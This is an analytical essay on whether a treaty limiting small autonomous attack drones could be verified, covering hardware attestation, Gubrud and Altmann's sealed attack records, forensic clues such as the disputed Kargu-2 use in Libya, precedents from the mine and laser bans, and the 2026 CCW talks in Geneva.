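Scharre and Lamberth warn that countries cut off from a technology work harder to make their own. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said contained no Chinese parts. According to CNTR Monitor, any university aviation department can put together a small drone from freely available components.

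Scharre and Lamberth's history includes one major success in controlling supply. In 1607 Japan's new government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. It soon put them on salary whether they made guns or not, and it approved almost no orders except its own. Firearms faded from Japanese warfare for about 250 years. But this worked because one government controlled every gunsmith and had no foreign enemy whose weapons it needed to match. China comes closest to having that kind of control over drone parts, and it has close ties to one of the armies that a treaty would have to restrain.

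Even if controls can't stop production, they might reveal it. The Philippines has urged members of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, to cooperate on tracing components and monitoring supply chains for uncrewed systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a related proposal that countries share confidential financial data on robot production and parts, and allow occasional inspections. A million four-rotor drones need four million motors, so an honest supplier would roughly know the size of a customer's programme.

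That would help to check a cap on numbers, but the civilian market could hide many attack drones. CNTR Monitor puts global sales of civilian drones at $8.8 billion in 2022 and forecasts almost $55 billion for 2030. A million attack drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, which is about 6 per cent of the 2022 market and less than 1 per cent of the market forecast for 2030. The records would also contain little information about the drones' autonomy.

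### Chips that prove what they run

A chip that could prove which program it was running would let inspectors keep checking after they had left. Some data-centre chips already work on this principle, using a small sealed processor beside the main chip. When the main chip starts, the sealed processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the code. The inspector sends a random number, and the sealed processor signs it together with the fingerprint, using a secret key that never leaves that processor. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches an approved program, the inspector knows which program the main chip loaded.

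Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mostly discuss chips in data centres, but they also consider putting chips with these guarantees in drones to show that a human stays involved. They call the idea "quite speculative" and admit that a state could stop providing this proof and break its commitment at any moment. They think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

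An interrupted proof may give useful warning of a slow build-up, as the expulsion of inspectors does. If the drones are already packed beside a border, the warning might come only minutes before the attack. It would also be ambiguous, because drones at the front lose their radio links all the time and a state could blame jamming for the interruption.

Aarne and Petrie think a stricter chip, which refused to run unapproved software, would give stronger guarantees. The owner could no longer just stop cooperating, but could still remove the chip. They leave open how to build it into a drone so that nobody could swap it for an ordinary one when war came, and how rivals could check this without learning too much about the rest of the drone. The V2U's Jetson Orin is a plug-in module, which suggests how easy a swap can be.

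A genuine proof could also mislead. The approved program might find a truck and wait for an operator's signal before attacking, but a second computer at the ground station could send that signal automatically. The chip's report would then be accurate even though no person had chosen the truck.

The technology is also years away. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that controls built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari argues that such hardware only has to reveal tampering, as inspectors' seals do at nuclear sites, and need not be impossible to break. This is sensible for a data centre, where an inspector can return to check the seal, but not for an attack drone, which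 destroys its seal when it explodes.

Most proposals for checking AI through chips are also designed for much larger projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The developers of YOLOv5, the recognition program reportedly used in the V2U, say that training it takes between one and eight days on a single data-centre chip. A thousand chips running for two months do at least 7,500 times as much work, so a system designed to detect projects of that size would miss the training of a drone's targeting software.

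### Watching tests and exercises

An army can train recognition software in an office, but it has to fly drones to learn whether a hundred of them can divide up targets while someone jams their radios. Such a test requires a range, targets, jammers and crews. Baker notes that the superpowers used radar to track each other's missile tests during the Cold War. The 1991 START treaty also required them to exchange, without encryption, the data that missiles transmitted in flight.

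Drone tests are harder to spot than tests of long-range missiles that cross an ocean, because a hundred quadcopters can practise in one valley and look like birds on radar. The public learned of the American test with 103 Perdix drones more than two months later, when the Pentagon announced it. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, since they can detect powerful jammers from a distance and photograph rows of wrecked target vehicles by satellite.

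Observers who attended an exercise could learn more by comparing the number of strikes with the number of operators. Suppose 200 drones hit 200 separate targets in two minutes, with ten operators who each need at least ten seconds to look at a target. The operators could approve at most 120 strikes in that time, so either software chose some of the targets or people chose them in advance. To rule out advance selection by people, the observers would have to place the targets themselves and keep the positions secret from the crews. An army might accept this once, as a demonstration, but it could still run its autonomous tests elsewhere.

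The Vienna Document already requires European states to announce military exercises, generally when they involve at least 9,000 troops or large numbers of tanks or other heavy weapons. An exercise with 50 soldiers and 500 drones would fall far below those thresholds, so a drone agreement would have to count drones instead. That change to the rules would be modest, but the inspections used to check compliance have broken down where they matter most. Graef (2025) writes that, since the invasion of Ukraine, the policy of EU and NATO members has excluded military inspections in Russia and Belarus.

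Armies at war can also do much of their testing in combat, as Russia appears to have done with the V2U.

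## Can investigators tell whether a human ordered an attack?

Investigators can more easily establish what a drone did in an attack than what it might be able to do. An army that had kept sealed records could show fairly convincingly that its operators chose the targets. If it kept none, or refuses to show them, investigators have to rely on wreckage and other traces, which seldom reveal whether a human made the decision.

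### A sealed record of every attack

The main proposal is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which the physicist Mark Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can prove that a drone's software has no autonomous option, so they would check instead that a human ordered each attack. Armies could keep remotely operated weapons but would have to record every use of them.

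The Gubrud–Altmann rule shifts the burden of proof to the accused state, which has to produce a record of a person picking the target. Under a plain ban, the accuser would have to show that software picked it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, offers the idea as an answer to diplomats who had begun to doubt that a ban could be verified. A state that can't produce the record has at least broken its duty to keep records, whatever software the drone carried.

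The scheme has five steps:

1. During an attack, the control station records the video and data that the operator sees, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records what its weapon does. The state keeps both records.
2. A sealed device at the control station computes a short fingerprint of the record, called a hash, and stores it with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public. A second glass box on the drone stores a hash of the drone's record and the time the weapon fired.
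3. Right after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time to the drone by radio, and the drone's glass box stores them too.
4. Inspectors from the treaty's own organisation visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work, and copy the hashes and times.
5. Later, the inspectors ask for the full records of some attacks, which they choose at random or because something looked suspicious. They compute the hashes again and compare them with their copies.

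Altmann, who restated the scheme in 2024, expects the last step to come months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year. By then the record should no longer be useful to an enemy.

A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that a sealed processor can compute for a program. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Finding one by guessing would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Inspectors can therefore hold the hash of a record they have never seen, and the state can't swap the record later without their noticing.

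### One recorded attack

Suppose an operator attacks a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood, using a quadcopter that drops a bomb and flies home.

| Time | At the control station | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.0 | The operator marks the launcher on the screen, and the record begins | The camera follows the launcher |
| 14:03:22.4 | The operator orders the attack, and the glass box stores the time | |
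| 14:03:22.6 | | The bomb drops, and the drone's glass box stores the time |
| 14:03:25.0 | The record ends, and the glass box computes its hash, 7c1e… | |
| 14:03:25.2 | | The drone's glass box receives and stores 7c1e… and 14:03:22.4 |

On their next visit, the inspectors copy the entries from both boxes. The order came 0.2 seconds before the bomb dropped, so it could have caused the drop. The drone's copy of 7c1e… shows that the drone was in contact with this control station at about that time.

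Nine months later, the inspectors ask for the record. Suppose the video shows a civilian walking up to the launcher before the order, and the army cuts out those two seconds. The hash of the shortened file is b90d…, which doesn't match the original hash. Changing the hash in the army's glass box wouldn't help, because the inspectors already have a copy of the original.

Suppose the drone attacked by itself, and the army later filmed an operator giving the order. The drone's glass box would show a bomb dropping at 14:03:22.6, but the inspectors would have no record of an earlier order from any control station and no hash that matches the film.

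A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or what the original contained. One damaged bit on a hard drive can cause a mismatch just as deliberate editing can, so an honest army would need good backups, and inspectors should worry more about a pattern of mismatches than a single one.

The clocks on the drone and at the control station also have to agree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. After three hours the drift could exceed the 0.2 seconds between order and attack, so even an unaltered record could show the bomb dropping before the order. Crews could prevent this by setting the drone's clock from the control station before each flight, since it would drift by less than 0.04 seconds in half an hour.

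### False and missing records

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true when it was sealed. A staged film would also have a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is difficult to forge.

The trail is still useful, because an army would have to commit to one version of events before it knew what other evidence would emerge. The enemy may have filmed the same attack, a satellite may have photographed the road, and a captured operator may talk. A false record would have to agree with all of this evidence. An army might manage that for one attack, but it would be much harder for thousands.

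A true record can also show a person who barely decided anything. Gubrud and Altmann criticize the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons for requiring an operator to "select" targets without explaining whether that meant marking one on a screen or just saying "Go". They want the operator to take an unmistakable action, and the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The second requirement is very strict now that software routinely highlights targets. The film of the control station would at least let inspectors see whether an operator studied a target for ten seconds or approved forty targets in a minute.

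The names in the record would also help a court. When software selects the target, responsibility could fall on the engineers who developed it, the company that made the weapon or the commander who deployed it, according to Small Wars Journal. Under this scheme, a named commander would have accepted responsibility before the attack.

Unregistered drones are a more serious gap. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but an unregistered drone leaves no hash, and random checks of the records can't reveal an attack that is missing from them. Altmann proposes combining the records with visits to bases, observation of exercises, witness statements and internet searches. Gubrud and Altmann also expect weapons tests to expose cheating, but that was more likely in 2013, before armies tested such weapons in combat.

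Wreckage would be more useful here than under a plain ban. If every legal drone had to carry a glass box, a wreck without one would be evidence of a violation, and investigators wouldn't have to examine its software. The accused state could still say that the drone wasn't its own or that the enemy had removed the box.

### Drones that don't come back

The five steps suit a large drone that fires a missile and returns to base. Most attack drones at the front in Ukraine explode on the target, which destroys any data stored on board. For these drones, Altmann proposes sending the information to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes.

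This variant no longer keeps the two records in separate places, so investigators lose a chance to detect a forgery from a discrepancy between them. And if the drone carries no glass box, a wreck without one is no longer evidence of a violation.

A complete record of an attack requires a working radio link just before impact, where the jamming that pushes armies towards autonomy is usually worst. Suppose an operator picks a truck from a kilometre away, the link fails, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone. The attack is legal, but the record stops when the link fails, so inspectors can't tell whether the drone hit that truck or another one. An army that let its drones choose their own targets could also blame jamming for its incomplete records.

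Sending only a hash of the drone's record would need far less radio capacity than sending video, but the explosion would destroy the record itself. A treaty could instead forbid any attack without a live link. This would greatly improve the records, but armies that face heavy jamming would probably reject it.

Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem because their cable could carry the record along with the video and commands. STM, a Turkish arms company, offers such a cable as an option on an operator-flown attack drone with a range of 10 km. The scheme would therefore work best for fibre-optic drones and large reusable ones, which also have the least need for autonomy.

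### Cost, secrecy and unfinished tests

Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little because armies already record their remotely operated attacks and hashing software is widely used. He is right about data storage. The two 15-second videos in the example, one of the screen and one of the operator, total about 7.5 megabytes at 2 megabits per second each. Recordings of a million such attacks would fit on one large hard drive, and their hashes and times would take up about 40 megabytes.

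Altmann compares the cost of the sealed boxes with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This makes sense for a drone that costs millions, but a $50 box would add a tenth to the price of a $500 drone. If an inspector spent five minutes checking each box, a million drones would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 inspectors working for a year. Most of the drones would have exploded by then, so inspectors would have to concentrate on control stations, which are fewer and last longer.

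Secrecy is a smaller problem. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times would show how often each unit attacked and when it was busiest. An army might accept this if the inspectors collected the data late enough.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann called their scheme a conceptual sketch and "not the final word". Eleven years later Altmann still listed much unfinished work. Engineers need to develop the glass boxes and their communications and test them in simulations. Someone has to write the rules for drones that destroy themselves and decide how to treat automatic defences against incoming missiles. Computer scientists should study systematically how states could cheat and how to stop them. Tests on real equipment would need governments to cooperate, as Britain and Norway did when they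 practised checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

Altmann thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He suggests that an army could start sealing its records without waiting for a treaty and give the hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. An army that often faced false accusations would have a selfish reason to do this.

### Clues without a record

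When the accused state offers no record, investigators can examine the drone and how it behaved. Kallenborn argues for this approach in an essay based on *Sherlock Drone*, a journal article he wrote with Marcel Plichta. He does not expect it to stop all use of autonomous weapons, but he hopes the risk of exposure and sanctions would deter the worst uses.

| Clue | What it suggests | Innocent or misleading explanations | Strength |
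|---|---|---|---|
| No receiver for orders | Nobody could direct the drone after launch | It flew to fixed coordinates | Strong if the drone also has recognition software |
| A chip made for AI | The drone could recognise targets | Many remotely operated drones use such chips for homing | Weak |
| No such chip | The drone probably couldn't recognise targets by camera | Ordinary processors and simpler sensors may be enough | Fairly strong evidence against autonomy |
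| Flight logs and video | When orders arrived and what the drone did next | Damage, encryption or tampering | Potentially the strongest |
| Reactions faster than a person's | Software reacted | A person may have chosen the target earlier | Weak |
| More drones than people could control | Software chose some of the targets | Planners set the routes before launch | Weak, but stronger if the drones adapt |
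| Intercepted orders, training and doctrine | The army planned to use autonomy | Plans and practice differ | Varies |

A missing receiver is much better evidence than an AI chip because it is much rarer among legal drones. Suppose investigators think at first that there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack was autonomous. Each new clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if autonomous) / P(clue if remotely operated)

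Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone was autonomous. If every autonomous drone has an AI chip and 60 per cent of remotely operated ones do too, finding a chip raises that chance to only 16 per cent. If half of autonomous drones lack a radio receiver but only 2 per cent of remotely operated ones do, finding no receiver raises it from 10 to 74 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the V2Us without modems are such useful evidence. A missing receiver can quickly lose its value as evidence, however, because drones controlled through fibre-optic cable need no radio. Investigators who overlooked the cable and its connections could easily mistake one for an autonomous weapon.

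Kallenborn thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That holds for a drone that has to recognise trucks on video, at least until ordinary processors can do this well, but not for Harpy, which detects radar signals and needs no such chip.

The speed of an attack is weak evidence of whether a human ordered it. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to reach a truck 300 m away. An operator could choose the truck in two or three of those seconds, so the attack would look much the same to a bystander whether a person or software chose the target. Even if the drone swerved in a way no human could manage, software may have been steering it towards a target that a person had picked. Investigators would need to know when the target first came into view and when the drone turned towards it, which would require good sensors in the right place.

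The number of drones is similarly weak evidence, because investigators rarely know how many operators were on duty or whether planners set the routes in advance. Kallenborn suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events. If a column of trucks turns off the road after the launch and fifty drones follow the trucks into different villages, the drones can't be flying fixed routes. Altmann looks for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. He treats such a split as a reason to ask for the records, which is sensible because neither clue proves much alone.

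The flight log could be the best evidence of whether a human ordered an attack, if investigators can read it. Examiners have had most practice with commercial drones, and they can test their tools on a collection of drone data compiled by the US standards institute NIST (Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh, 2022). Kallenborn notes that military drones have no such reference material, may encrypt their data and may destroy themselves to keep it from an enemy. Home-made drones vary too much for a standard method, and *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) calls drone forensics "relatively unexplored".

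### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt to establish whether a drone attacked without a human order concerns Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the internationally recognised government, backed by Turkey, began an offensive against forces led by Khalifa Haftar. One of its weapons was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by STM that dives at its target and explodes.

The claim comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document mostly about breaches of UN sanctions. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

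The panel's wording does not establish that autonomous machines hunted people, although newspapers reported the episode as perhaps the first time they had. The panel describes how the weapons had been programmed, but the "or" leaves open which kind of drone carried out any given attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack. As WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, noted, the panel did not explicitly say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

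An article in The Verge presented a line about "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's troops. In the original, the previous sentence is about Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems, which probably suffered the losses.

The panel may also have used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" loosely. It wrote of the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions", as if every drone that circles before attacking were autonomous. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that experts have long argued over whether the two terms mean the same thing. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the Verge article for law students.

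Turkey denied the claim. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of the country's defence industry agency, as saying the Turkish forces' procedure for "issuing the final order works very clearly" and that humans also control the flight to the target. But Demir conceded that Turkey had the technology to field a drone that could attack autonomously. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told reporters that the drone needed "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times.

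STM's advertising makes this harder to judge. The company said the Kargu-2 used onboard machine learning to respond to targets such as vehicles and people, but that could describe a drone that finds a target and then waits for permission. In a later press release, STM called one version "fully autonomous" and also described it diving on a target "under operator control". STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargus divide themselves between a mock vehicle and a group of people. The video is good evidence of what the company could do in 2025, but it does little to establish what happened in Libya five years earlier.

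The panel had little evidence about whether a human ordered the attack. Its sources for this part of the report were confidential military contacts, the UN mission in Libya, think-tank papers, social media and its own analysis. The pandemic had restricted its travel, and it reached Libya only in late November 2020, months after Haftar's forces had left the Tripoli area. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is one page long. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the panel could hardly have known that they were flying without an operator.

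The panel was also mainly investigating breaches of the arms embargo. To show that Turkey had broken it, the panel only had to establish that Turkish weapons had reached Libya, regardless of who chose the targets. It listed the Kargu-2 among those weapons. When the panel asked about supply chains, Turkey either did not reply or gave no details.

Kallenborn thought the panel had strongly implied autonomous use. McDonald was more sceptical, noting that missiles and howitzers were used in the same battle, which made it hard to say which weapon had hit whom. Both accepted that the drone could attack autonomously and that no outsider knew whether it had. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn reduces the dispute to whether an operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. That remains the fairest reading, and no public evidence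 shows whether an operator did so.

A wreck probably wouldn't have shown whether a human ordered the attack, because the Kargu-2 can attack autonomously or under an operator's control. Investigators would expect to find a receiver and recognition software whichever mode the crew had used. The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to Libya, and identifying that weapon would almost be enough, since it is built to choose which radar to attack. For the Kargu-2, investigators would have needed a readable flight log, intercepted radio traffic, a crew member willing to talk, or a sealed record from the control station. Turkey could have used a sealed record as evidence for its denial, but no treaty required anyone to make one.

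## Could a treaty work without strong verification?

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors, and some have lasted for decades. The successful ones mostly ban weapons that armies could do without, or cover conduct that outsiders can see. A treaty on small autonomous drones would have neither advantage. It could still influence what some states buy and sell, but it would give a state little reason to trust that a hostile neighbour was complying.

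### How common unverified agreements are

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. They use four levels:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
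- **Consultation:** a party can raise a concern, but there is no binding procedure for dealing with it.
- **None:** the agreement has no oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. Strong verification dates mainly from the late Cold War and the years just after it. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none, and the 2010s two. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

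These figures come from a two-day event at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about 60 professionals, researchers and students worked with an existing database. The analysis shows signs of haste. The 40 per cent figure refers to weapons in one heading but to agreements in the text. Wan and colleagues also list the SALT treaties of the 1970s as examples of independent inspection, although Scharre and Lamberth note that the two superpowers relied on their own means of verification, such as satellites.

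A bigger limitation is that the four levels show what each agreement provides for, not whether states complied. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. They appointed no inspectors, but anyone on the shore could count the ships, and the agreement is still in force. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states need some way to see whether a rival is complying, though not necessarily formal inspections.

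### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It doesn't ban making them, and it has no inspectors. Armies also use many lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and some of these can damage eyes, so the protocol exempts blindness that a lawful laser causes incidentally. No army is confirmed to have used blinding lasers on any scale since the protocol was adopted.

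Inspectors would have struggled to verify the ban on blinding lasers for some of the same reasons they would struggle with drones, but a violation would leave evidence. An eye surgeon who treated a dozen soldiers with burnt retinas would recognize the cause. Armies also had little reason to cheat, since lasers that only dazzle stayed legal.

The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines is much broader. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped. Members report on their stocks every year and can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate. Campaigners do much of the monitoring, using evidence from deminers, hospitals and photographs.

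Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has laid anti-personnel mines across much of the front in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army, also outside the treaty, has used them for decades. The United States used almost none after 1991 but supplied some to Ukraine in late 2024.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine is also a member, but the treaty doesn't let a state leave while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.

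These countries left because they were worried about Russia, which had never promised to give up mines, so better inspections would not have kept them in the treaty. They left openly, with six months' notice. The treaty had also slowed their return to mines. Finland, for example, had destroyed more than a million and had to start again. A state returning to autonomous drones would face no such delay, and might not withdraw first.

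The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has a similar record. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed it. Russia and Ukraine did not sign, and both have used these weapons in their war. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave.

The cluster munitions treaty also sets an awkward precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons, because its negotiators saw a sensor that picked out a target as a protection for civilians. The treaty allows a shell with fewer than ten small bombs if each weighs more than 4 kg, can find a single target for itself, and disables itself if it fails to explode. The German SMArt 155 shell, which qualifies, releases two small bombs that search the ground below for armoured vehicles, with no human choosing the vehicle.

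Scharre and Lamberth, writing before the withdrawals, judged the bans on lasers, mines and cluster munitions largely successful. But compliance with all three can be partly checked without inspectors. Mines and unexploded bomblets, for example, lie in the ground for years, and trained people can identify them. The wreckage of an autonomous drone, however, seldom shows that anyone broke a rule.

### What makes restraint last

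Scharre and Lamberth explain the record of arms control by whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit if a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Most countries have given up gas, but the countries that have nuclear weapons keep them because they are so useful, even though they are more horrible than gas. A limit is workable if the line is clear, armies can obey it in battle, few countries need to agree, and each side can see what the other is doing.

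Legal status matters surprisingly little in this account. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet without any treaty, after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one. Before the 1925 ban on gas was ratified, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it.

Small autonomous drones do badly on most of these conditions:

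| Condition | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Small autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes, because dazzling is nearly as useful | For many states, but not those that fear invasion | No, especially where jamming is heavy |
| Perceived horror | High | High, because they maim civilians for years | Fairly high, but it concerns the decision and not the wound |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Clear | Unclear in battle |
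| Few states needed | Few states were developing them | No | No |
| Fear of retaliation in kind | Some | Weak | Weak, unless the victim can tell who chose the target |
| Violations visible without inspectors | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Of the six, horror is the best for drones. In a poll published in October 2026, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, and the survey firm Dynata, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting a treaty. Their dislike of the weapons is still probably real, but it may be harder to turn into outrage at a particular attack, because a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as someone killed by a remotely piloted one.

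A clear line is hard to draw for a technology that is still changing. The Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a ban on a new weapon should focus on the weapon's intended purpose, as the laser ban does. In September, the CCW's expert group instead based its test on what a system can do.

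Armies might also find it hard to obey the rule in battle. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first making sure the crews were safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. A drone crew under jamming would have a similar problem. If the link fails before the operator has picked a target, the crew can obey the rule and waste the drone, or break it by letting the software choose the target.

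In this respect, the attack drones now used at the front seem more like submarines than blinding lasers, which is a bad sign for an unverified ban.

### When an unchecked promise is worth making

A state can sensibly sign a ban that it can't check if the harm from being cheated is small enough. Suppose the state gains *B* if its rival keeps the promise and loses *L* if the rival secretly breaks it, both compared with having no ban. If *q* is the chance that the rival cheats, signing pays when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*, or

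*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss from being cheated is three times the gain from mutual restraint, the state should sign only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 25 per cent. New Zealand has no enemy within range of a small drone, so its *L* is close to zero and it can sign however likely it thinks cheating is. Poland's *L* is large, and it has good reason to put *q* above 25 per cent.

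Inspections help by lowering *q*. A treaty without them could try to lower *L* instead, by banning the use of autonomous drones but letting states develop the software. A state that found its rival cheating could then respond within days. The 1925 gas ban worked roughly this way, since it banned only use and many countries kept stocks for retaliation.

This agreement is more realistic than a full ban, but every member would be ready to break it at short notice. It also works only if the victim of a violation can recognise it.

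### What states want

The number of states that want a binding treaty depends on what counts as support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 that support one in general. Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the text drafted by the CCW's experts, and 70 of those were among the CCW's 128 members. During the November conference, most press reports of "around 100" took their figure from a headline by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding treaty or open to negotiating one.

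On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution called for talks on "an instrument", which need not be binding, so it was easier to support than a treaty.

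Support is lower among the states that participate most in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries most active in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding treaty, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

Most supporters favour a two-part treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that people can't adequately control or use lawfully, and restrict the rest by limiting their targets, area and duration of use. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations in October. Their proposal set a timetable but left the specific prohibitions to the negotiators (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). None of the seven is a leading drone power, and most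 have no hostile neighbour.

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty. Russia says the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty reply that those laws were written for decisions made by people. Both governments also want these weapons and are protecting them from restrictions.

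China was not among the five opponents. It has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might not cover a drone that its crew could recall.

Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every UN region and found that governments privately hold a wider range of views than support for or opposition to a treaty. Some of that variety could help, because a state that rejects a full treaty might accept a narrower rule.

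Accounts of this argument hardly mention verification. Neither Jurist nor Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that either side gave it as a reason in November. One reason may be that the CCW's protocols are rules for conduct in war, which governments are used to signing without provisions for inspection. Supporters may also see little benefit in raising a problem they can't solve, while opponents don't need another objection as long as they can block any decision.

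If a binding text came close to adoption, the United States would probably raise this objection, as it did against the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group, whose mandate was ending. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. The seven countries had wanted 25 days, all in 2027.

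Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so the whole week's talks were informal (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Løvold, whose sympathies are with the treaty's supporters, describes how the wording then weakened:

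| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was. By 2:00, supporters had given up the promise of a binding treaty, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

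States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it is binding until they have drafted it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

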